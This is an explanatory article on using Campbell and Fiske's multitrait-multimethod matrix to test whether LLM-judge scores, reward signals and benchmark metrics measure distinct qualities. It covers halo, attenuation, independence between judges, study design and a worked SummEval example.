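# Multitrait-multimethod validation of AI evaluation metrics and reward signals

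## What the multitrait-multimethod matrix tests

The multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix is a table of correlations used to test whether scores with different names measure different things. Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed it in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* as a check on psychological tests of personality and ability. Researchers have since applied it to artificial intelligence, where developers score a system on many named qualities at once and often train the system on those scores.

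A typical case runs as follows. A developer has one language model grade the answers of several others and asks for five marks per answer: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The marks go into a spreadsheet with one column per quality, and the five columns rise and fall together. An answer with a high mark for correctness nearly always has a high mark for style, and the system at the top of one column sits near the top of the other four. The developer has five numbers for every answer and no idea whether they carry five pieces of information or one. (Published data are messier. In the 12,000 judgments that *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) collected from a version of GPT-4o on these five criteria, correctness, completeness and style moved closely together, while safety and conciseness mostly went their own way.)

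The columns may agree because the qualities themselves are correlated. A model with good knowledge of a subject tends to give answers that are more accurate, more complete and clearer.

The judge's five marks may also reflect a single overall impression, which psychologists call halo. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of twelve models grading student essays, defines halo as correlation among a rater's sub-scores beyond what true ability explains. A high correlation alone doesn't establish halo, because answers that are better on one criterion may really be better on the others. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike objected that a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality was too high. He was probably right, but he had only common sense to judge what the correlation should have been.

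Or the systems in the spreadsheet may differ mainly in size and age. Newer, larger models beat older, smaller ones at almost everything, so any two columns will correlate even if the qualities they are meant to measure have little to do with each other. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the usual statistical models of benchmark scores extract one dominant dimension, which appears to be a proxy for model size.

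One judge's table of correlations is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because they all predict large positive correlations throughout. But they call for different responses. If good answers are good in every way, the developer can drop a few columns and lose little information. If the scores mostly reflect a halo effect, the "safety" column is not a check on safety, and an unsafe answer that reads well will pass. If the correlations come from differences in system size, they may weaken when the developer compares systems of similar size, which is often the comparison that matters.

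### Terms

A *construct* is the quality that a score should measure, such as honesty or coherence. Campbell and Fiske call it a *trait*. Evaluators cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from scores. A *method* is the way of obtaining the score: a particular judge model, human rater, prompt, answer format or automatic check. Every score reflects both, so a correctness score measures correctness as marked by a particular judge under a particular prompt. *Method variance* is the part of the differences among scores that comes from how the evaluator obtained them. What counts as method variance depends on what the score should measure. If a judge prefers short answers, the resulting differences are method variance when the score should measure correctness, but they are mostly what the evaluator wants to measure when the construct is conciseness.

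*Reliability* is the share of a score's variance that is not random error. Campbell and Fiske place it on a continuum with validity, where reliability is agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait and validity is agreement between two very different ways. Comparing two scores from the same judge on the same answer tests reliability, while comparing the judge's score with an expert's is much closer to testing validity.

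*Construct validity* broadly concerns whether a score measures the construct it names. *Convergent validity* means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and *discriminant validity* means that measures of different traits stay distinguishable. Testers had always looked for agreement, but the 1959 paper argued that a test can also fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else. Its classic example was a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Three of that test's subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, and on average slightly more with subtests of mental alertness. This left little reason to believe that social intelligence was a separate trait.

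A *general factor* is one underlying dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among many scores. A biographical account from the Personality Project traces both this idea and the concept of reliability to two papers that Charles Spearman published in 1904.

An *LLM judge* is a large language model that replaces human raters in scoring or comparing the outputs of other AI systems, roughly as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. A *reward model* is a network trained, usually on people's choices between pairs of answers, to give any answer a single numerical score. A *reward signal* is any score that a model is trained to increase, whether it comes from a reward model, an LLM judge with a rubric or an automatic check. The same judge can be used for both evaluation and training. The University of New Hampshire's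 *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes search systems in which the judge that ranks the competitors also filters their training data or supplies the labels. Errors in such a judge's measurements also affect the training target.

### Why two traits and two methods

Campbell and Fiske's remedy for the spreadsheet is to measure each quality a second time, in a different way, and to correlate everything with everything. Some arithmetic shows why this helps. Suppose that each mark is the sum of the trait, a method component that colours every mark from the same source, and random error, all independent of one another. Suppose also that the judge and a human rater have separate method components of equal strength. On a standardised scale, let $a^2$ be the trait's share of the variance, $m^2$ the method's share, and $\rho$ the correlation between correctness and style as traits.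 Then:

- correctness and style from the same source correlate at $a^2\rho + m^2$;
- the judge's correctness and the human's correctness correlate at $a^2$;
- the judge's correctness and the human's style correlate at $a^2\rho$.

A correlation of 0.60 between the judge's marks for correctness and style can arise from heavily overlapping traits with no halo ($a^2 = 0.8$, $\rho = 0.75$, $m^2 = 0$) or from nearly separate traits with a great deal of halo ($a^2 = 0.4$, $\rho = 0.25$, $m^2 = 0.5$). Comparing the judge's marks with the human's distinguishes the two cases. With overlapping traits, the judge's and human's correctness marks correlate at 0.80, and the judge's correctness marks correlate with the human's style marks at 0.60. With halo, these correlations are 0.40 and 0.10. The marks with halo are nevertheless more reliable, at 0.9 against 0.8, because a repeated impression does not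 count as random error.

A second method without a second trait would not have been enough. If judge and human scores correlate at 0.50 on correctness alone, both may be tracking correctness, or both may be giving credit for length and polish. Telling these apart requires scores for another quality. This incomplete design is the common one. Sunkavalli observes that researchers mostly evaluate essay-scoring models only by their agreement with humans. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske found the psychological literature full of studies that measured either one trait by two methods or several traits by one method.

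This check does not detect the effect of differences in size among the systems. Larger systems score higher on every quality by every method, so size raises the correlation between the judge's correctness ratings and the human's style ratings, just as real overlap between the two qualities would. Campbell and Fiske found the same problem in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial items. One analysis attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor, a little over a fifth to the form of the items and a little over a tenth to their subject. The general factor might have been real competence gained in a workshop, or it might equally have been practice with multiple-choice answer sheets. They called it "uninterpretable" without more dissimilar methods and more independent traits. Evaluators of AI systems who know the models' sizes can also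 compare models of similar size, or include size in a factor model, as Kearns does.

### The four kinds of cell and the four criteria

Measuring two traits with two methods gives four columns of scores, and the correlations among them fall into four kinds. The sketch below shows only half of the table because the table is symmetric.

| | Judge: correctness | Judge: style | Human: correctness | Human: style |
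|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correctness** | reliability | | | |
| **Judge: style** | different trait, same method | reliability | | |
| **Human: correctness** | same trait, different method | different trait, different method | reliability | |
| **Human: style** | different trait, different method | same trait, different method | different trait, same method | reliability |

The technical names are less friendly. Reliabilities are *monotrait-monomethod* values, and they replace the 1s that normally run down the diagonal of a correlation table. Correlations between the same trait measured by different methods are *monotrait-heteromethod* values, and the line they form is the validity diagonal. Different traits by the same method give *heterotrait-monomethod* values, and different traits by different methods give *heterotrait-heteromethod* values. Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

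1. The correlations on the validity diagonal differ significantly from zero and are large enough to encourage further work. This is the evidence of convergence.
2. Each of them is higher than the correlations in its row and column between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. Each is also higher than the correlations between that measure and measures of other traits obtained by the same method.
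4. The traits show the same pattern of correlation with one another whichever methods supply the scores.

Meeting the last three criteria is evidence of discrimination. The fourth compares patterns of correlation across pairs of traits, so it needs at least three traits and can't be applied to a two-by-two grid, which has only one pair. In the arithmetic above, overlapping traits pass the first three criteria, with 0.80 against 0.60 on both the second and the third. Halo passes the second, at 0.40 against 0.10, but fails the third, at 0.40 against 0.60. The third criterion exposes halo because it uses other marks from the same judge as the comparison. Campbell and Fiske thought that measures in their field usually failed it.

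One of their oldest examples looks rather like the judge's spreadsheet. In 1934 Kelley and Krey published data on schoolchildren who rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and took a word-association test for the same traits. Different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78 within the children's ratings, while the same trait correlated at 0.10 to 0.16 across the two methods.

A recent application to AI had far better results, but it still shows why the first criterion is too easy to meet. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) examined language models that play a human user with a given personality. It compared six facets of personality across three pairs of methods in 20 combinations of model and set-up, for a total of 360 tests. Convergence was significant in 99% of the tests, but only 79% met the second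 criterion, 71% met the third, and 68% met all three. Respectfulness passed every time, while the weakest facets at discrimination were creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, which most people would also have trouble telling apart.

The criteria are rules for reading the matrix, not a statistical model. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) want to keep the logic, but in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* they object that raw correlations mix real relationships with measurement error and that the original paper gave no formal test for comparing one cell with another.

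### The ceiling that reliability sets

Measurement error matters here because it pulls correlations towards zero. If two scores $x$ and $y$ each consist of a true part plus random error, and the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true parts, then the errors add to the variance of each score and contribute nothing to their covariance. It follows that

$$r_{xy} = \rho_{xy}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad |r_{xy}| \le \sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}},$$

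where $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation, $\rho_{xy}$ the correlation between the true parts, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ the two reliabilities. This is the attenuation rule: an observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a judge's marks have a reliability of 0.90 and a human's 0.50, the ceiling is 0.67, and a judge-human correlation of 0.60 is close to the best that anyone could get.

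The rule shows how far noise can lower a correlation. In the schoolchildren's data, honesty had a reliability of 0.80 in the ratings and only 0.38 in the word-association test, so the ceiling on the correlation between the two measures is 0.55. The observed correlation was 0.12, so noise explains some of the disagreement but far from all of it. Honesty and school drive, both rated by other children, correlated at 0.78 under a ceiling of 0.84. Dividing the correlation by the ceiling gives an estimated correlation of about 0.92 with the noise removed, so the children's ratings barely separated the two traits.

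That last figure calls for caution because marks from the same source tend to share errors. A judge that misreads an answer may mark it down on all five criteria in the same reply. The errors then no longer cancel out, which can inflate correlations within one method, even above the ceiling.

Evaluators can also easily credit a judge with reliability that comes from variation in the answers. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. A standard reliability coefficient, computed on the 180 answers with usable verdicts, was 0.52. It was also 0.52 for the error-free verdicts, which Zhu knew in advance from having constructed the answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at the measured 4.7%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how widely the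 answers varied in quality. A single judge with a single prompt contributes no variance of its own, so its errors cannot be separated from differences among answers and checklist items. To assess the judge, an evaluator has to vary the judge or the prompt, or compare the verdicts with correct ones. Reliability estimated on one set of answers also does not give the ceiling for another set.

### How often AI benchmarks offer such evidence

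Very few AI benchmarks come with anything close to a full matrix. The broadest count is in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), for which 29 expert reviewers examined 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers, by a generous standard that a paper could meet by using realistic tasks or by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of benchmarks for similar qualities, the closest thing in the review to convergent evidence, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without an estimate of error, a reader cannot tell whether a low correlation between two benchmarks means that they measure different things or that one of them is noisy.

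Practice may have improved since 2024, though probably not by much. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, write that few benchmarks, if any, have been through construct validation, so a new benchmark can only be compared with older ones that may themselves be invalid. Trochim, in the textbook chapter *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, says that the matrix has had little use even in social research, because it requires measuring every trait by every method and yields a judgment rather than a single coefficient. Marsh and colleagues call it widely used, but add that some researchers give up on it. For AI, the main obstacle is the crossed design. Benchmark developers choose their own concept and format together, and nobody varies one while holding the other fixed. To apply Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to 56 existing benchmarks, Desai and colleagues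 had to group them by concept and compare the groups. They used something like the original grid only for a few subsets where the formats happened to vary.

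## Choosing the traits, the methods and the unit of analysis

An evaluator who wants a full matrix usually has to design one, which means deciding which qualities to score, how to score each in more than one way, and whether a row of data stands for one answer or a whole system. A poor choice on any of these can make valid scores look invalid, or the reverse.

### Traits with predicted relations

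A correlation of 0.7 between correctness and completeness indicates a problem only if the evaluator had reason to expect a lower one. The evaluator therefore needs to write down which traits should be related, and roughly how strongly, before seeing any scores, because otherwise any result is easy to explain away.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) predicted which correlations should be high, but not how high. It correlated a new self-report questionnaire for language models with the BFI-44, a personality questionnaire written for people. The prediction was agreement only where theory links two scales, such as boldness and openness, and low correlations between unrelated scales. Human ratings can often supply the expected size of a correlation, so researchers don't have to rely on common sense as Thorndike did. If experts' marks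 for correctness and style correlate at about 0.3 once noise is removed, a correlation of 0.8 between a judge's marks is too high.

The results also depend on how closely related the chosen traits are. The two weakest facets in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* were creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, which psychologists usually count as parts of openness. The two ought to correlate, so their pass rates of about 30% to 65% on the second and third criteria are a mild failure. Emotional volatility, which has no close relative among the six facets, passed every time. Almost any judge will look poor on a grid of near-synonyms and too good on a grid of unrelated traits, so it is better to include at least one close pair and one distant pair.

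Edits can also make definitions concrete. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes a judge's construct validity with two numbers, one for edits that should change the verdict and one for edits that should not. For correctness, an evaluator might change a right date to a wrong one, and separately reword a sentence without changing its facts. Both numbers are necessary because a judge that gives every answer the same mark passes the rewording test perfectly. For a matrix, the most useful edits change one trait and leave a related one unchanged. For example, deleting a true and necessary step harms completeness but not correctness. If nobody can write such an edit, the two traits are probably not distinct enough to test.

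### Methods and what each rules out

Comparing two methods can expose only the errors they do not share. The second method can range from rerunning the same judge, which changes almost nothing, to checking the answer against a known fact.

| What the evaluator changes | What agreement then rules out | What the two methods still share |
|---|---|---|
| The run, with the same judge and prompt | Run-to-run noise | Everything else |
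| Prompt wording or scale direction | Dependence on one wording or on the numbers | The model |
| Answer format, such as a score or a choice between two answers | Habits in using a scale | The model |
| Judge family | Quirks of one developer's models | Whatever language models have in common |
| Human raters in place of a judge | Errors peculiar to language models | The rubric, and biases common to people and models |
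| A verifiable check, such as a unit test or word count | Differences of opinion | The answers, and any mistake in the choice of check |

Even a change that should be trivial can affect the scores. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the description of each quality level but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They also ran the normal scale twice to measure how often each judge repeated its own score. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its score 97.7% of the time but gave the equivalent score on the reversed scale only 80.8% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Without the repeat rates, the two judges would look about equally robust, but reversal lowered Gemma's agreement by about four times as much as GPT-5.4's. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, agreement on the reversed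 scale was below the repeat rate in 34 of 35 combinations.

The size of this effect also varied by trait, with six of the seven judges least affected when rating the summaries' consistency with the source text and most affected when rating coherence or relevance. Method variance of this kind can lower one correlation on the validity diagonal without affecting another. Averaging the scores from the two scale directions improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 settings, though mostly by 0.02 or less. The averaging is therefore worth doing, but reversing the scale makes a weak second method because the same model produces both scores.

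Answer format has larger effects. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, split 350,000 judgments into parts due to the system, the prompt, the judge and their combinations. One part is a judge's tendency to favour particular systems more than other judges do. If $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ the variance of this favouritism, the reliability of a ranking by a single judge approaches

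$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2}$$

as the number of prompts grows, and cannot go higher. When judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, this ceiling lay between 0.60 and 0.79 on four sets of prompts. It rose to between 0.80 and 0.93 when Anand dropped a weak judge, an old one and a duplicate from the panel of nine. When judges chose between two answers instead, the ceiling was 0.99, although this estimate rests on only 11 systems. The choice format had a method effect of its own: a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

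Using human raters removes errors peculiar to language models, as long as nothing else changes at the same time. Sunkavalli first compared halo in judges and humans when the two groups used different scoring schemes. When the judges scored the same traits as the humans, the difference reversed direction. If humans fill in one rubric and the judge another, the matrix can't separate the effect of the rater from that of the rubric.

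Verifiable checks are the most independent method, and they also show which way a judge errs. Zhu built the science answers from known parts, which revealed that the judge credited 10.4% of missing elements but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Comparing the judge with another lenient judge would have hidden this leniency. Few traits have such a check. Unit tests can stand in for the correctness of code and a word count for conciseness, but nothing comparable exists for tact. A check that covers only one trait adds a cell to the validity diagonal but doesn't help compare traits within a method.

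### One answer or one system

The rows of the data can be single answers or whole systems, and this choice can change the matrix considerably even when the marks are the same. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) describes three ways to correlate scores for summarisation systems. Researchers can average each system's scores and correlate the averages, correlate the systems' scores within each document and average those correlations, or pool all the summaries. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) lists a fourth, which groups the scores by system.

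Averages nearly always correlate more. Suppose that a share $b$ of the variance of each score lies between systems, that the systems' true levels on two scores correlate at $\rho_B$, and that the remaining differences between answers correlate at $\rho_W$. If those differences are independent from answer to answer, and each system gives $n$ answers, then

$$r_{\text{answers}} = b\rho_B + (1-b)\rho_W, \qquad r_{\text{systems}} = \frac{b\rho_B + (1-b)\rho_W/n}{b + (1-b)/n}.$$

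Anand found that systems accounted for only 4% to 5% of score variance on two common sets of prompts. With $b = 0.05$, $\rho_B = 0.9$ and $\rho_W = 0.2$, two traits correlate at 0.24 across answers and at 0.79 across averages of 100 answers. Averaging removes noise, but it also removes nearly all the differences between individual answers, leaving mostly the tendency of some systems to score higher than others on every trait.

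Correlations between a judge and a human on the same trait rise too. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic metrics for text, reports that these metrics perform better at system level than at sentence level, and that the two levels can lead to different conclusions. A strong validity diagonal at system level is therefore good evidence for a leaderboard but poor evidence for a reward signal, which has to distinguish better from worse answers to the same prompt.

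Prompts cause a similar problem, because a hard prompt lowers every score on every answer to it. Comparing answers within the same prompt removes this effect, and *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) cites work on machine translation in which doing so considerably reduced confounding. But each prompt then supplies only a few answers. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) notes that with fewer than about 30, if all the translations of a sentence are perfect except for one with a trivial slip, that translation becomes an extreme outlier and dominates the correlation. A safer procedure is to subtract each prompt's average from the scores, separately for each trait and method, and then pool the prompts.

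Such adjustments can change the results considerably. *EviDial* (2026), a study of depression interviews, recorded whether each of nine symptoms could be assessed under five protocols. The same symptom correlated at 0.74 across protocols, and different symptoms under the same protocol at 0.31. Subtracting each participant's overall mean changed these to 0.62 and −0.07. Much of the apparent overlap between symptoms therefore came from overall differences between participants. The adjustment overcorrects slightly, since subtracting the mean from nine unrelated, equally variable scores makes them correlate at −0.125, so the −0.07 does not show that the symptoms exclude one another.

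### Too few systems, or too similar

Choosing systems as the unit usually leaves very few rows. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* had 25 models, and with 25 independent rows an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.75. The persona study used 75 simulated people per cell, which narrows the interval to between 0.31 and 0.65. Both intervals are too wide to show that a same-trait correlation of 0.50 is higher than a different-trait correlation of 0.40, as the second and third criteria often require. Rank correlations, like those Desai and colleagues computed between benchmarks, are also imprecise when there are few rows. In simulated data from *CSTS* (2025), a benchmark for clustering time series, estimated rank correlations differed from the true value by an average of 0.16 with 10 observations, 0.09 with 30 and 0.05 with 100.

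The number of systems can also overstate the number of independent observations. Anand's 42 systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each, and configurations of the same model are not independent. Using the model as the unit of analysis lowered the single-judge ceiling on one benchmark, MT-Bench, from 0.60 to 0.40.

Systems of similar quality cause a different distortion by lowering the scores' reliability. Suppose a score has true variance 4 and error variance 1, giving a reliability of 0.8. Halving the standard deviation of true quality cuts the true variance to 1 and the reliability to 0.5, even though the judge makes the same errors. By the attenuation rule, the highest possible correlation between two such scores falls from 0.8 to 0.5. This matters for comparisons among the strongest current models. When Anand kept only ten of them, the systems' share of the variance fell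 to 2.8% on MT-Bench and 1.9% on a set of prompts chosen to separate systems, but was still 15.7% on Arena-Hard.

Adding old and weak models restores the spread in scores, but it also brings back the correlations that come from model size and release date. The range of models should match the intended use. If the scores will be used to choose between this year's leading models, the matrix should be built from those models, with more prompts to make up for the reliability lost to the narrower spread.

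### Are two LLM judges two methods?

Using models from two developers as the two methods costs less than collecting human ratings, but the models may share a halo. In the earlier example, where halo supplied half of the variance, correctness correlated at 0.40 between judge and human, and correctness with style at 0.10, so the scores failed the third criterion.

If a second judge replaces the human and the two judges share four-fifths of their halo, correctness correlates across judges at 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80. Correctness and style correlate at 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 across judges and at 0.60 within one judge. The scores pass the first three criteria and closely resemble scores without halo for overlapping traits, where the same three correlations were 0.80, 0.60 and 0.60. A shared misunderstanding of a single trait is even worse, because if both judges mistake length for completeness, only the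 correlation between their completeness scores rises, and that correlation counts as evidence of validity.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested for this directly in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. They used 42 judges (15 base models and 27 trained, prompted or recalibrated variants) to score answers from two benchmarks in Indian languages. In the most informative part of the study, five base judges and three human raters marked the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight languages. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

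| Rubric | Judge–judge | Judge–human | Human–human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |

On the first two rubrics, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but agreed with people much less. A table with only the judge–judge column would have suggested that the judges could replace the human panel. By the attenuation rule, if the judges shared only what humans share, the judge–human correlation should be roughly the square root of the product of the judge–judge and human–human correlations, which is 0.36, 0.36 and 0.50 for the three rubrics. The observed correlations are 58%, 67% and 83% of those values. Judges and humans were tracking related but different things. The gap was smallest for task quality, which the paper treats as the one objective rubric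 because it covers task constraints that a rater can verify.

The comparison is fair only if the judge and the human are compared with the same reference. An average of three raters is less noisy than one rater, so other scores correlate better with it. On task quality, comparing the judges with the three-person average raised their correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, which made them appear to exceed the human level of 0.474. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore held out one person at a time and compared that person and each judge with the average of the other two. They report the results as angles whose cosines are the correlations. On task quality, the judges averaged 60.7° and the held-out humans 56.4°, or correlations of about 0.49 and 0.55. On linguistic acceptability, the angles were 75.4° and 64.4°, or correlations of about 0.25 and 0.43.

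Averaging two judges was enough to match a single human on task quality. On linguistic acceptability, averaging five judges reached 67.6°, and the authors extrapolate that an unlimited number would reach 66.5°, still worse than the human 64.4°. On hallucinations, the extrapolated limit misses the human level by only 0.8°, too small a gap to support the paper's conclusion that no panel of any size would reach it. The comparison also favors the judges, because it compares a whole panel with one person.

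The training results come from the other benchmark, on community health. Fine-tuning three open models on human labels, with preference training added, widened the spread of their scores from 0.32 to 1.08 times the human spread, but their average angle to the human scores stayed between 87° and 88°. At most 3.5% of the change in scores at any stage was towards the human ratings, so training mostly made the judges use more of the scale. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the health labels merge 15 annotators without identifying them, which makes it impossible to tell how well a human would have done. The base judges' average correlation with those labels was only 0.09, which may be partly due to noise in the labels.

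Agreement among judges would be less troubling if their mistakes were independent, and several groups have measured this against trusted labels. The usual summary is the effective number of judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, where independence predicted almost none. The corresponding effective number for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8 across three datasets.

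It is less clear whether changing developers helps. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Anand found that open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them, while serving the same model through another provider produced at most 5% of the disagreement seen between different models. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The three most similar pairs of judges in the *Geometry* study also came from different developers. Model family seems to be a useful but unreliable guide to independence, and it probably matters less among the strongest models.

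Hossain and colleagues found much lower error correlations, about 0.07, between leading models and small open-weight ones. But the small models chose the better answer only 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Many of their errors must therefore be close to random, and random errors don't correlate with anything. Using such an unreliable judge as a second method would lower the validity diagonal and do little to reveal a bias that strong judges share.

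Sampling one judge repeatedly is weaker still. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) estimated error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated votes from Qwen3 models on one benchmark. For the smallest of these models, moving from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. They also replaced judges while keeping the answers fixed. Only two of 18 upgrades to the next size or release produced a reliable gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next, and no judge came first on all four datasets. A judge's exact version is therefore part of the method, and upgrading it halfway through a study introduces a new method.

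Two LLM judges are best treated as two raters within one broad method. Agreement between them rules out the quirks of either model, but it can't replace agreement with a human or a verifiable check, particularly on matters of taste.

### A table that looks like a matrix

Arranging metrics by trait and method is not enough to make a multitrait-multimethod design. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine metrics for language models into such a table. It treats each output as a point in a space of meanings, and each metric as a distance or width in that space. Five metrics measure instability, such as how far answers move when someone paraphrases or translates the question. Two measure position, one measures coverage of opposing views, and the last measures the stability of the judge.

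Each method in this table measures only one trait. Paraphrasing is used only for instability, and prompting for both sides of a dispute only for coverage. There are therefore no correlations between different traits measured by the same method, so the third criterion can't be tested. If instability and coverage were unrelated, that could be because the traits differ or because the methods do.

A later grid in the paper crosses three traits with four methods, but it contains names of metrics and no data. The cells within a row also measure different things. In the alignment row, the cell for direct questioning is a model's distance from a reference position, while the cell for paraphrasing is the variance of that distance, which measures instability. The only correlation that Sakhawat and colleagues discuss, −0.41 between political slant and coverage of viewpoints, comes from someone else's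 study. The paper's description of the three dimensions as "orthogonal" is therefore an untested proposal.

Some of the metrics would be hard to test even with data, because metrics that share a component can correlate for purely arithmetical reasons. The translation score divides the distance between languages by the paraphrase score, and the reasoning score is a ratio of two paraphrase scores. The paper is still useful as a catalogue of things to vary, and it sensibly separates where a model's answers lie from how much they move. Turning it into a validation study would require measuring alignment, coverage and a third trait separately under each kind of prompt, using the same quantity throughout each row.

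### A checklist for a minimal design

1. **Traits.** Choose at least three, with one pair that should correlate and one that should not. Write down the expected range for each pair before collecting scores, and check that no two scores share an ingredient.
2. **Methods.** Use at least two, of which one is a human panel or a set of verifiable checks covering every trait. Add a second LLM judge as a further column, never as a replacement for the human one.
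3. **Crossing.** Score every trait by every method on the same answers and with the same rubric. Record the judge's version, the prompt, the scale direction, the order of the answers, and whether the judge marked the criteria jointly or one at a time.
4. **Repeats.** Have two people mark each answer, and run each judge twice on at least part of the sample. Switch off response caching first. Anand's provider initially returned a stored copy for 99.8% of the repeat runs, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.
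5. **Unit.** Use systems for claims about a leaderboard and answers to the same prompt for claims about a reward signal. In the second case, remove each prompt's average before pooling.
6. **Numbers.** Count independent units. With 200 of them, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.60, which is about the least that makes the criteria usable.
7. **Range.** Include answers or systems as varied as those the scores will meet in use, and report the spread of every score next to its reliability.
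8. **Agreement.** Report judge–judge, judge–human and human–human correlations separately, with single raters on both sides of each.

A study with three traits, two human raters and one answer to each of 200 prompts requires 1,200 human marks. A test of a reward signal requires at least twice as many, because it needs two or more answers to each prompt.

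## Reading a matrix by hand

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, came close to such a design early on and printed every correlation, so their matrix is a good one to practise on. It is no guide to current judges, because its summarizers date from 2021 or earlier and its LLM metric ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Statisticians now often fit a model to such data instead of reading the table, but Marsh and colleagues point out that these models often fail to converge and can leave it unclear what is trait and what is method. Looking at the raw correlations first takes little effort.

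### Three experts, four qualities

The data come from SummEval, a public collection in which 17 systems summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts marked every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether its parts fit together), consistency (whether it sticks to the facts of the article), fluency (whether the sentences are well written) and relevance (whether it picks out what matters). Xiao and colleagues averaged each expert's marks for each system, so each row of data is a system, the four qualities are the traits and the three experts are the methods.

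The correlations are Kendall's $\tau$, which depends only on rankings. Seventeen systems form 136 pairs, and $\tau$ is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The table gives the values for Experts 1 and 2.

| | Coh. 1 | Con. 1 | Flu. 1 | Rel. 1 | Coh. 2 | Con. 2 | Flu. 2 | Rel. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coherence 1** | (0.96) | | | | | | | |
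| **Consistency 1** | 0.35 | (0.98) | | | | | | |
| **Fluency 1** | 0.59 | 0.44 | (0.97) | | | | | |
| **Relevance 1** | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.65 | (0.92) | | | | |
| **Coherence 2** | **0.79** | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.74 | (0.98) | | | |
| **Consistency 2** | 0.57 | **0.74** | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.41 | (0.98) | | |
| **Fluency 2** | 0.26 | 0.48 | **0.53** | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.44 | (0.96) | |
| **Relevance 2** | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.74 | **0.79** | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.41 | (0.98) |

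The values in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how consistent an expert's scores for the systems are across articles. They are high because each score averages 100 articles. They do not measure whether the expert would give the same summary the same mark again. The bold values are the validity diagonal.

**Convergence.** The four bold values are 0.79, 0.74, 0.53 and 0.79. Adding the third expert brings the number of same-trait correlations to twelve: 0.69 to 0.81 for coherence, 0.68 to 0.79 for consistency, 0.72 to 0.79 for relevance and 0.40 to 0.63 for fluency. If two rankings of $n$ systems are unrelated, $\tau$ has a standard error of

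$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}},$$

or about 0.18 for 17 systems. Even 0.40 is more than two standard errors from zero, so all twelve pass when taken one at a time.

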